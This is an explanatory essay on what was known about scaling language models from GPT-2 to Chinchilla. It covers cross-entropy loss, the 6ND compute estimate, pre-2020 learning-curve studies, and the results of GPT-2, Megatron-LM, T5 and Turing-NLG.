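# What was known when language models were first scaled up: the evidence from GPT-2 to Chinchilla

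## Language models, loss and compute, and what the scaling bet claimed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Google's BERT, among the best-known language models of 2018, had about 300 million parameters. By May 2020 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, had trained a model with 175 billion.

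OpenAI, and to a lesser degree Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, spent heavily in 2019 and 2020 on the expectation that much larger language models would be much more useful. That decision, the scaling bet, had to come before the large model existed, so it rested on a forecast. How well founded the forecast was depends on what researchers had measured by then, and on what they could have measured for little money. The main events fall within a little over three years:

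- 14 February 2019: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, appeared in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).
- Late 2019 and early 2020: NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft presented models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters.
- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published formulas for how prediction error falls with model size, data and compute. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.
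- May 2020: Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- March 2022: Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, presented DeepMind's Chinchilla, a smaller model with far more training text, and corrected the rule for dividing compute between the two.

### Predicting the next token

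A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, according to its technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). In English, a token is on average somewhat shorter than a word. The text collection Kaplan and colleagues used held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

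The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A model that supplies each factor on the right can therefore assign a probability to any text. A program can also use the model to generate text by drawing a token from the model's distribution, appending it to the text and repeating.

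Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the penalty is about 2.53. Training computes this penalty at every position in a very large collection of text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters, batch by batch, to lower the average. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token is the right answer.

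The average penalty per token is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. The loss that matters here is measured on text the model did not see in training, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats per token. No model can reach zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

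Older papers mostly report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, meaning the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and the same is true of loss per token. Absolute values from two laboratories are therefore often not comparable, but the rate at which loss falls as models grow is easier to compare.

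A suitable prompt can turn many useful tasks, such as translation, summarization and question answering, into next-token prediction. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends where the answer would begin, a model that puts a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin" has answered the question. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the prompt contains only an instruction, and few-shot use when it also contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Both leave the model's parameters fixed, whereas fine-tuning, the standard method in 2019, changes them by training the model further on examples of one task, usually thousands or more.

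### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

A model's parameter count follows from its shape. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. In the usual configuration, a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion parameters. The embeddings, tables that convert each token and its position into a list of numbers, add about 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embeddings out of N. This makes almost no difference for GPT-3, but embeddings make up about a third of the parameters in the smallest model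 of the GPT-3 family, which has 125 million. Whether N includes embeddings can therefore affect a forecast that starts from small models.

D counts every token the model processes in training, including repeats. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. They sampled more often from the sources they thought were better, so the model processed Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages.

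Compute follows from the other two. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. This estimate leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that the omitted part was less than 10% of the total for the models they considered. The formula is meant for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. It is still widely used for such models, for example in *Understanding Reasoning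 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days because the raw operation counts are awkwardly large. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) likens the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates that a model of GPT-3's size would train in 34 days on 1,024 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. OpenAI used the older V100 for GPT-3.

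The formula also shows that the same compute budget can train models of different sizes. GPT-3's budget could have trained a model with 350 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, or one with 35 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal allocation is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C. Finding it requires knowing how loss depends on N and D, which the formula does not include.

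### What a small exponent means

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·xᵇ. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, it appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent b. Researchers who find such a line over a range of small models can extend it with a ruler to larger ones, and the result is a forecast. A scaling law, in this field, is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. For models with ample data and long training, Kaplan and colleagues wrote it as

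L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens.

An exponent of 0.076 is small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times as large. But loss is a logarithm, so a small cut in it can mean a larger percentage cut in perplexity. For a model at 3 nats, a 5% cut in loss lowers perplexity from about 20 to about 17.

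The same line could be used to argue for or against spending more. Each further 5% reduction in loss requires doubling the size of the model, so returns diminish steeply in absolute terms. But they diminish at a steady, predictable rate, so a laboratory that expects its budget to grow tenfold can roughly estimate the improvement it will get. The formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss below its irreducible part and towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten at some point. Over a limited range, a curve with a floor can look much like one without, so it is hard to tell from small models where the flattening will begin.

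### The five claims

For heavy spending on much larger models to make sense, five things had to be true:

1. Loss would keep falling with scale, well beyond the sizes that anyone had tried.
2. Lower loss would bring useful abilities.
3. A laboratory could buy the compute.
4. Engineers could build and train a model of that size.
5. Researchers could divide the budget well between model size and data.

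OpenAI barely distinguished its expectations about loss from its expectations about abilities. In the GPT-2 announcement, it treated tasks such as translation and question answering as subsets of general language modelling, and so expected performance on them to improve with more compute and data. Radford and colleagues described as "speculation" their view that a model with enough capacity would begin to perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict that text.

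But a reliable forecast of loss does not by itself forecast how useful a model will be, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to zero, its average loss drops by only 0.0005 nats, which nobody would notice on a graph. A model could also lower its loss without becoming more useful, by getting better at predicting the quirks of its training text, a worry that Brown and colleagues raised about their own work.

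In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the growth of training runs, but also pointed to a technical limit, the difficulty of making many chips work usefully on one model at the same time. Even a rich laboratory could fail at this. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, while a V100 chip had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so running the model meant splitting it across many chips.

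A mistake in dividing the compute budget between model size and training data would be harder to notice than the other possible failures. If loss had stopped falling, or the chips had proved impossible to coordinate, the laboratory would have found out. A laboratory that splits its compute badly still gets a working model, quite possibly the best so far, and may not learn that the same money could have produced a better one. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is usually feasible to train a model of this size only once, so the laboratory has to estimate the best split beforehand and has no second large run to check the estimate against.

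### Three grades of evidence

The evidence on these claims falls into three grades. Researchers had already measured some of it when the laboratories made their decisions. Nobody had measured the second grade, but a cheap experiment could have, using the chips, software and text available at the time. The rest could come only from the large run itself. A question is checkable in advance if existing measurements or cheap experiments would have settled it.

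A "small" run here is one that takes a small fraction of the large run's compute. The GPT-3 family illustrates the proportions. According to Brown and colleagues' figures, the smallest of its eight models took 2.6 petaflop/s-days, about 1/1,400 of what the largest took. The four smallest, with up to 1.3 billion parameters each, took 53 petaflop/s-days together, or 1.5% of the large run. The 13-billion-parameter model alone took 7%, which is harder to call small.

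A single claim can draw on more than one grade of evidence. Researchers can use small models to establish, with little compute, whether loss follows a straight line up to a billion parameters, but they can only extrapolate to 175 billion until somebody trains a model that size. They can also test small models on arithmetic or translation, but those tests will miss an ability that first appears at large scale. Engineers can measure a huge model's speed and memory use by running it for a few hours, but they still won't know whether training will stay stable for weeks. Prices are easier to establish because a laboratory can ask for a quotation.

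A paper's publication date is only the latest date by which its authors knew the result, and people inside OpenAI could act on measurements that outsiders had not yet seen. "The means of the day" is a demanding standard, because it counts an experiment as available even if no one had thought of running it. The standard is fair for judging whether an error was avoidable in principle, but whether the people involved were careless depends on how obvious the experiment would have looked to them at the time.

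## Learning curves measured before 2020

The claim that loss would keep falling with scale had the longest history of measurement of the five claims behind the scaling bet. A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen examples against the amount of data it trained on. By 2019 researchers had been fitting formulas to such curves for about 25 years, sometimes to decide whether a long training run was worthwhile.

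### From handwritten digits to a billion words

In the early 1990s, training a network on 60,000 handwritten digits took three weeks at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, worked out how to predict the result from smaller runs. They assumed that test error falls towards a floor as a power law:

test error = a + b / D^α

where D is the number of training examples and a is the floor. Error on the training examples themselves starts low and rises towards the same floor. Half the sum of the two errors therefore estimates a, and their difference isolates the power law. The team fitted the formula to three smaller runs of a new network and forecast that, with all 60,000 examples, its error rate would be less than half that of the older network. They then carried out the full run, and Cortes and colleagues report good agreement with the forecast.

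Learning curves for text could cover a much wider range of dataset sizes. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill of Microsoft trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Nobody had to label the examples, since any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, all the way to a billion words.

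A curve that stopped at one million words would have misled Banko and Brill. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, includes such a curve, and the gains seem nearly exhausted because a relation that is straight on a logarithmic axis flattens on the linear axis used there. The ranking of the methods also changed with scale. A trivial method that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion. When they sampled the mistakes that one method still made after a billion words, they attributed 57% to informative words absent from its training text, which more text might fix, and 42% to contexts that the method's features could not resolve, where more text would not help.

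Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, studied language models themselves, on sets of 100,000 to 284 million words. These models estimated the next word mainly by counting short word sequences. Goodman, also at Microsoft, combined many of the known improvements and compared the result with a standard model that uses only the two preceding words. The combination cut perplexity by 50% on the smallest set and 41% on the largest, so the improvements helped somewhat less when there was more text. The practical benefit was also small, with a speech recognizer making only 8.9% fewer errors. Goodman called practical gains of this kind hopeless, and remarked in passing that more training text would probably help as much as a comparable set of refinements.

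### Baidu's measurements in four domains

The broadest measurements before 2020 came from the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips (GPUs).

They followed roughly the same procedure in each domain. They took a model design with leading published results, shuffled its training set, and cut out subsets that doubled in size over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. They removed most of the techniques that keep a model from memorizing its data. On the smallest subset they trained models of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on a fixed, separate validation set. For each larger subset they scaled up the candidate sizes and searched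 again, usually adjusting training settings such as the learning rate. Each point on the final curve therefore shows the error of the best model they found for that amount of data.

Most of the language and speech models were LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory. The rest of the language models were recurrent highway networks, which work in a similar way but do more processing at each step. In every domain, error followed a power law in the amount of data:

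| Task | Data | What the team changed to vary model size | Exponent for error | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Subsets of 4.5 million sentence pairs | Width of the LSTM layers | −0.128 | – |
| Language modelling, words | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset | Weights per layer | −0.066 to −0.070 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Language modelling, characters | 0.01% to 4% of the same set | Weights per layer | −0.094 to −0.095 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
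| Image classification | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | Number of layers and filters | −0.309 | 0.57 |
| Speech recognition | Subsets of 11,940 hours of speech | Weights per LSTM layer | −0.296 to −0.299 | – |

Based on theory, researchers had expected an exponent of −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, as in opinion polls, a sample four times as large halves the error. Error on real tasks fell far more slowly, and it fell slowest in word-level language modelling.

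Within a domain, a better design lowered the whole curve but barely changed its slope. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks have considerably different structures, yet their word-level curves were almost parallel. Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones at every data size. If this holds generally, a better architecture brings a one-time gain, and further progress has to come from scale. Researchers could also compare designs on small data sets, with less compute. However, the methods Banko and Brill tested changed rank as data grew, so parallel curves are not guaranteed.

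Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed at this level until they had about 25 images per class. In the second, error falls as a power law in the amount of data. In the third, the curve should flatten as it approaches the irreducible error, but the team saw this only in toy problems.

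Some curves did flatten for other reasons. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, because each had run out of capacity. The largest language models also did worse than the straight line predicted, starting at about 10% of the Billion Word Dataset for word models and 2% for character models. The team treated this as a sign of poor training settings, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A laboratory whose curve flattened would therefore have had to rule out too small a model and poor tuning before concluding that further scaling no longer helped.

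The best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data, D. For two-layer word-level LSTMs, it grew as D^0.69, so with ten times the text, the best model had about five times the parameters. This relation gives the best size for a fixed amount of text, not for a fixed amount of compute.

### A joint formula for model size and data

Baidu's method could not predict the error of a particular model, because it required a new search at each data size. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) looked for one formula that predicts error from both model size and data size. They trained networks on six image sets and three text sets, with 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each. They varied network size mainly by changing the width, and held all other settings fixed.

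For a fixed amount of data, they found that error fell with model size as a power law and then levelled off at a height that depended on the data. For a fixed model size, the same happened as data grew. The simplest expression with both properties is a sum:

x = a / D^α + b / N^β + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and c is the error that remains when both are unlimited. A larger model shrinks only the second term, so increasing N alone eventually barely reduces the total error.

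This sum goes to infinity for very small models or data sets, whereas real error cannot get much worse than guessing. They therefore wrapped it in a second function, which is equivalent to

error = ε₀ × x / √(x² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of a random guess and η sets where learning begins. When x is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1, so the error is close to that of a random guess. When x is much smaller than η, the error is proportional to x and so follows the power laws. They chose this form for convenience and did not claim it was the true law.

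To test it as a forecast, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the constants using only models with up to 1/16 of the full parameter count and up to 1/8 of the data, then predicted the error of all the larger combinations. The largest run used for fitting needs about 1/128 of the compute of the full run if both make the same number of passes over their data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the predictions were off by 4.5% on average. On WikiText-103, a set of 100 million words from Wikipedia, the average deviation was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. Forecasts failed when the small models did little better than guessing, or when there were too few runs to determine the constants.

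The formula also yields a rule for dividing compute. Since compute is proportional to N × D for a fixed number of passes, they minimized that product while holding error constant, and obtained

α / D^α = β × b / N^β

(with the constant a set to 1). At the optimum, a 1% increase in data lowers error by as much as a 1% increase in parameters. They stated the rule in general terms and did not apply it to large language models. Aran Komatsuzaki studied the same question for language models in 2019.

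### Extending the curves to GPT-3

With Baidu's word-level exponent of −0.0656, ten times as much text cuts the loss by 14% (10^−0.0656 ≈ 0.86), and a hundred times as much cuts it by 26%. A loss of 4 nats per word would fall to 3.44 and then 2.96, and perplexity would fall from 55 to 31 and then 19. Halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text.

The number of parameters has to grow as D^0.69, where D is the amount of text, so a hundredfold increase in text requires 24 times the parameters. If both models make the same number of passes over their data, the 26% cut takes about 2,400 times the compute.

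GPT-3 lay far outside the measured range. Baidu's word-level models trained on at most about 400 million words. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens correspond to somewhat more than 200 billion words, over 500 times as many. Baidu's subsets spanned a factor of 400 in size, so reaching GPT-3 on a logarithmic axis would mean extending the line by slightly more than its measured length. The predicted loss there is about a third lower than at 400 million words.

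The gap in model size was larger. The largest language model that Rosenfeld and colleagues trained had 41 million parameters without embeddings, and GPT-3 has about 4,200 times as many. Their successful forecasts had covered a factor of 16 in parameters and 8 in data. Their largest language model was a Transformer-XL, a variant of the transformer, and it was the only transformer in either study. Neither study showed that a transformer with billions of parameters would stay on the line. Testing this required training larger transformers, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

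### Where the curves would flatten

For small classifiers, researchers could estimate the floor directly. Cortes and Jackel patented a procedure for finding the limit that flawed data places on accuracy, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*. In language modelling, losses were still too far above the floor to measure it, and estimates depended heavily on the formula. Baidu's power law has no floor, so it implies that every tenfold increase in text cuts the loss by another 14%, indefinitely. The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues has a floor, which their fitted constants for WikiText-103 put above 3 nats per word. Under that fit, further growth would soon have brought almost no improvement. The two teams used different data and models, and each formula closely matched its own team's measurements, so a good fit at small scale could not show which forecast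 was right.

A learning curve can level off well above the lowest possible error. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, trained "student" networks to reproduce labels assigned by a "teacher" network. The larger students had enough capacity to match the teacher exactly, and the labels contained no noise, so zero error was possible in principle. The students' error still levelled off well above zero. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, also documents "ill-behaved" curves, on which performance fails to improve as data grows.

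### Why the exponents have these values

No theory of the exponents existed in 2019. One would have made extrapolation safer, because it could have explained why the line should continue or bend. Cortes and colleagues had used statistical mechanics to obtain exponents between −0.5 and −1 for simple classifiers, but Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were so much smaller in magnitude.

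*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presented the first theory to predict such exponents for language models from measurements of the text itself. The theory applies when data is the limiting factor, and it uses two decay rates measured in a text collection. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls toward a floor as n^−γ. The statistical correlation between two tokens that are n tokens apart falls as n^−β.

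A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. With D tokens of training data, random noise in the estimated correlations is about D^−1/2, so a correlation is detectable only while n^−β is larger than that. This limits the usable context to roughly D^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to exploit all the context within that limit, the remaining loss comes mainly from the context beyond it. Putting the limit into n^−γ gives

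loss − floor ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predict an exponent of −0.185. For WikiText-103, they predicted −0.141. They then trained transformers from scratch on both sets, and the learning curves agreed with the predictions, although they had fitted no constants to those curves. These exponents describe only the part of the loss above the floor, so they are not directly comparable with Baidu's −0.066, which describes the whole loss.

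The theory does not cover the effect of model size. The experiments tested it only where the usable context was a few tens of tokens long, and it is not known whether it holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

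## GPT-2 and the larger models of 2019 and early 2020

The learning curves measured before 2019 came from small models, almost none of them transformers. Within the following year, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft each trained transformers with more than a billion parameters and published the results. OpenAI's GPT-2 came first and is the most informative about whether scaling was a good bet, because OpenAI trained four sizes of model on the same text and tested them on tasks they had not been trained for.

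### GPT-2's four sizes and its training text

Radford and colleagues compared four models, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest is equivalent to OpenAI's first GPT model, the second matches the larger version of BERT, and strictly only the largest is called GPT-2. Depth grows from 12 layers to 48 and width from 768 to 1,600. The team adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, by hand for each model.

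Most earlier language models had trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted text that happened to contain examples of many tasks, as when an English article quotes a French sentence and then translates it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was large enough, but much of it was unintelligible. Instead, they collected the pages behind every outbound link on Reddit, a discussion site, that had earned at least three points from other users. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, the collection, called WebText, held slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. They left out Wikipedia articles, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and links from after December 2017. The paper doesn't report the number of training steps or the compute used.

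### Zero-shot results, strong and weak

The first tests measured how well the models predicted text from existing benchmarks they had not been trained on. GPT-2 beat the best published result on seven of the eight. On WikiText-103, the set of Wikipedia articles that Rosenfeld and colleagues also used, its perplexity was 17.48, against an earlier best of 18.3. The largest gain was on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.63. It predicted the exact word in 52.66% of cases, and in 63.24% after the team filtered very common words, which rarely end a passage, out of its predictions.

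The exception was the Billion Word benchmark, the source of Baidu's language-modelling curves. GPT-2's perplexity on it was 42.16, about twice the earlier best of 21.8. Radford and colleagues pointed to the benchmark's large training set, which gave an advantage to models trained on it, and to its shuffled sentences, which leave a model no context beyond the current sentence.

Size does not explain all of these records. The 117-million-parameter model beat the previous best perplexity on LAMBADA and on WikiText-2, a smaller Wikipedia dataset, and the previous best accuracy on two parts of a test built from children's books. This model was no larger than its 2018 predecessor, so it must have beaten those records because its training text was broader or because the records were weak.

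For other tasks, the team wrote the task into the prompt and read the answer off the continuation. The scores varied widely:

- **Reading comprehension.** Given a document and a conversation about it, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs to 100. That matched or exceeded three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples. The best trained system was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.
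- **Translation.** From English to French GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Substituting words one by one from an automatically built dictionary does slightly better. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Even this surprised the team, which had removed non-English pages and later found only 10 megabytes of French in WebText.
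- **Summarization.** To get a summary, the team appended "TL;DR:" to a news article. On an average of three overlap measures GPT-2 scored 21.4, barely ahead of three randomly chosen sentences (21.0) and far behind the article's first three sentences (31.6). Without the hint, the score fell to 15.0.
- **Question answering.** GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Systems that searched documents for the answer managed 30 to 50%. Among the 1% of questions on which GPT-2 was most confident, 63.1% of its answers were right.
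- **Ambiguous pronouns.** It resolved 70.7% of the Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to. That was 7 points above the previous best, on a test of only 273 items.

Some test passages could have been in the training text. The team searched WebText for eight-word sequences from the language-modelling test sets and found an average overlap of 3.2%, less than the 5.9% between those test sets and their own training sets. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so memorized test text cannot account for much of that result.

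Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice, so the case for a larger model rested on the trend of improving scores.

### Reading a curve of four points

The paper's abstract says that performance improves in a "log-linear fashion" with model size, meaning that each doubling in size adds roughly the same amount. The benefit of size was clearest in question answering. The smallest model did no better than a rule that returns the most common answer for each type of question, which scores about 1%. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly.

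Four points constrain a curve only loosely. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes takes two of them, and fitting a line with a floor takes three, which leaves one to check the fit. The choice of test set also matters. On WikiText-103, the four models' perplexities of 37.50, 26.37, 22.05 and 17.48 correspond to losses of 3.62, 3.27, 3.09 and 2.86 nats per word. Adjusted for the unequal steps in size, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by 6.3%, then 4.8%, then 7.4%, with no sign of flattening. On the Billion Word benchmark the same calculation gives 4.5%, 4.9% and 1.4%, which on its own would have suggested that the gains were running out at a billion parameters.

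Radford and colleagues compared their results with Baidu's learning curves. They wrote that their own measurements were much noisier but suggested that similar trends held for individual tasks and continued beyond a billion parameters. This is a fair reading of the four data points. They described only the direction of the trend and did not fit a formula or forecast results for a larger model.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also reported that even the largest GPT-2 model still underfit WebText. A model that has begun to memorize its training text predicts that text much better than it predicts new text. GPT-2 did about equally well on both, and both scores improved together as the models grew. The loss on held-out text was also still falling when training stopped. These results were encouraging for scaling, since they showed that neither the text nor the method had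 reached a limit. But either a larger model or a longer training run can reduce underfitting, and the GPT-2 experiments could not show which was the better use of compute because they did not vary model size and training length against each other.

### NVIDIA's Megatron-LM

NVIDIA, whose chips most laboratories used to train their models, scaled GPT-2's design up to 8.3 billion parameters. *Megatron-LM* (first published 17 September 2019, revised March 2020) was written mainly to demonstrate a method for dividing one model among many chips. On its project page, *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA also described larger language models as "dramatically more useful" for completing articles, answering questions and holding dialogues, and cited BERT and GPT-2 as evidence of the benefits.

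NVIDIA trained on 174 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, news, stories and an open reconstruction of WebText. It removed the Wikipedia articles that appear in the WikiText-103 test set. Its models of 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters each trained for 300,000 steps, or about 157 billion tokens. As model size increased, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 19.31 to 12.76 and then to 10.81. Accuracy on LAMBADA, without OpenAI's word filter, rose from 45.2% to 61.7% and then to 66.5%.

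The improvement is large, and it extends GPT-2's range of model sizes by a factor of more than five. But when the WikiText-103 figures are converted into losses, the loss fell by 5.2% per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 3.8% between the second and third. The smaller gain could mean that the loss was approaching a floor. It could also be due to the fixed number of training tokens, because a larger model may need more text to perform as well as it can. With three models and one training length, NVIDIA could not separate these explanations.

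NVIDIA's smallest model has the same depth and width as OpenAI's second-smallest GPT-2 model, whose stated size of 345 million parameters is a slight undercount. NVIDIA's model had a lower perplexity on WikiText-103, at 19.31 compared with 26.37. On OpenAI's curve, an improvement of that size would take a model about three times as large. The most likely reason for the gap is that NVIDIA's training data included Wikipedia and OpenAI's did not. Plotting the two families as a single curve would therefore attribute to model size a gain that probably came from the training text.

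### Google's T5

In October 2019 Google presented T5, which differed greatly from GPT-2. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) compared many ways of pretraining and fine-tuning a model. In the last stage of the project, they combined the best choices and tested how much scaling up improved the results.

T5 has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the output. In pretraining, a program removes short spans amounting to 15% of a text, and the model learns to restore them. The text came from web pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. Simple filters removed repeated passages, lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing curly brackets, which usually indicate program code. This left about 750 gigabytes, nearly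 20 times the size of WebText.

The team trained five sizes on about a trillion tokens each and fine-tuned them on 24 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests meant to be hard for the systems of the day, the scores were:

- 63.3 with 60 million parameters
- 76.2 with 220 million
- 82.3 with 770 million
- 86.4 with 2.8 billion
- 88.9 with 11 billion, just below the human score of 89.8.

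The 11-billion-parameter model set new records on 18 of the 24 tasks.

T5 was weaker at translation, where it set no record on any of the three language pairs. On English to Romanian, a fiftyfold increase in size, from 220 million parameters to 11 billion, raised its score only from 28.0 to 28.1, while the best existing system scored 38.5. Raffel and colleagues thought the weak results might be partly due to their English-only pretraining text. They also noted that the best translation systems generated extra training data by a method that T5 did not use.

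Raffel and colleagues also asked what a laboratory should do with four times as much compute. This was the closest any of these projects came to asking how to divide a compute budget. They started with a model of 220 million parameters, trained on 34 billion tokens, and used the extra compute in several ways. That model scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE. Training it for four times as many steps raised the score to 74.7. A model twice as large, trained for twice as many steps, reached 77.2, and a model four times as large, trained for the original number of steps, reached 78.0. Averaging the outputs of four separately trained models gave only 71.7, although this was the best option for summarization and two of the translation pairs.

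Using all the extra compute for longer training was therefore usually the worse choice. The other two options were nearly tied. Doubling both model size and training steps did better on five of the seven groups of tasks, mostly by small margins, and quadrupling the size did better on two. Raffel and colleagues concluded that larger models and longer training can complement each other. They did not fit a formula, and they compared scores after fine-tuning, not loss. Researchers could not have used the experiment to work out how to divide a compute budget a thousand times larger.

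Another comparison separated the effect of scale from that of other choices. Training the baseline model on a trillion tokens, about 30 times the original number, raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 73.9. Adding the improved training recipe at the same model size raised it to 75.6, so about 40% of the total gain came from choices unrelated to scale. The small effect of 30 times more text suggests that a model of 220 million parameters had little capacity left to use more text.

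### Microsoft's Turing-NLG

Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, a blog post, introduced a 17-billion-parameter model, the largest published until then. The post appeared on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Microsoft wanted the model for writing assistance in Office, summaries of documents and emails, and digital assistants that answer questions in full sentences. It justified the model's size by citing "the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results".

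To make the comparison fair, Microsoft used NVIDIA's training settings, the same type of text and the same number of tokens, 157 billion. It trained no smaller versions, so the effect of size can be measured only against NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model. Doubling the size lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.81 to 10.21, a reduction in loss of about 2.3%, and raised accuracy on LAMBADA from 66.5% to 68.0%.

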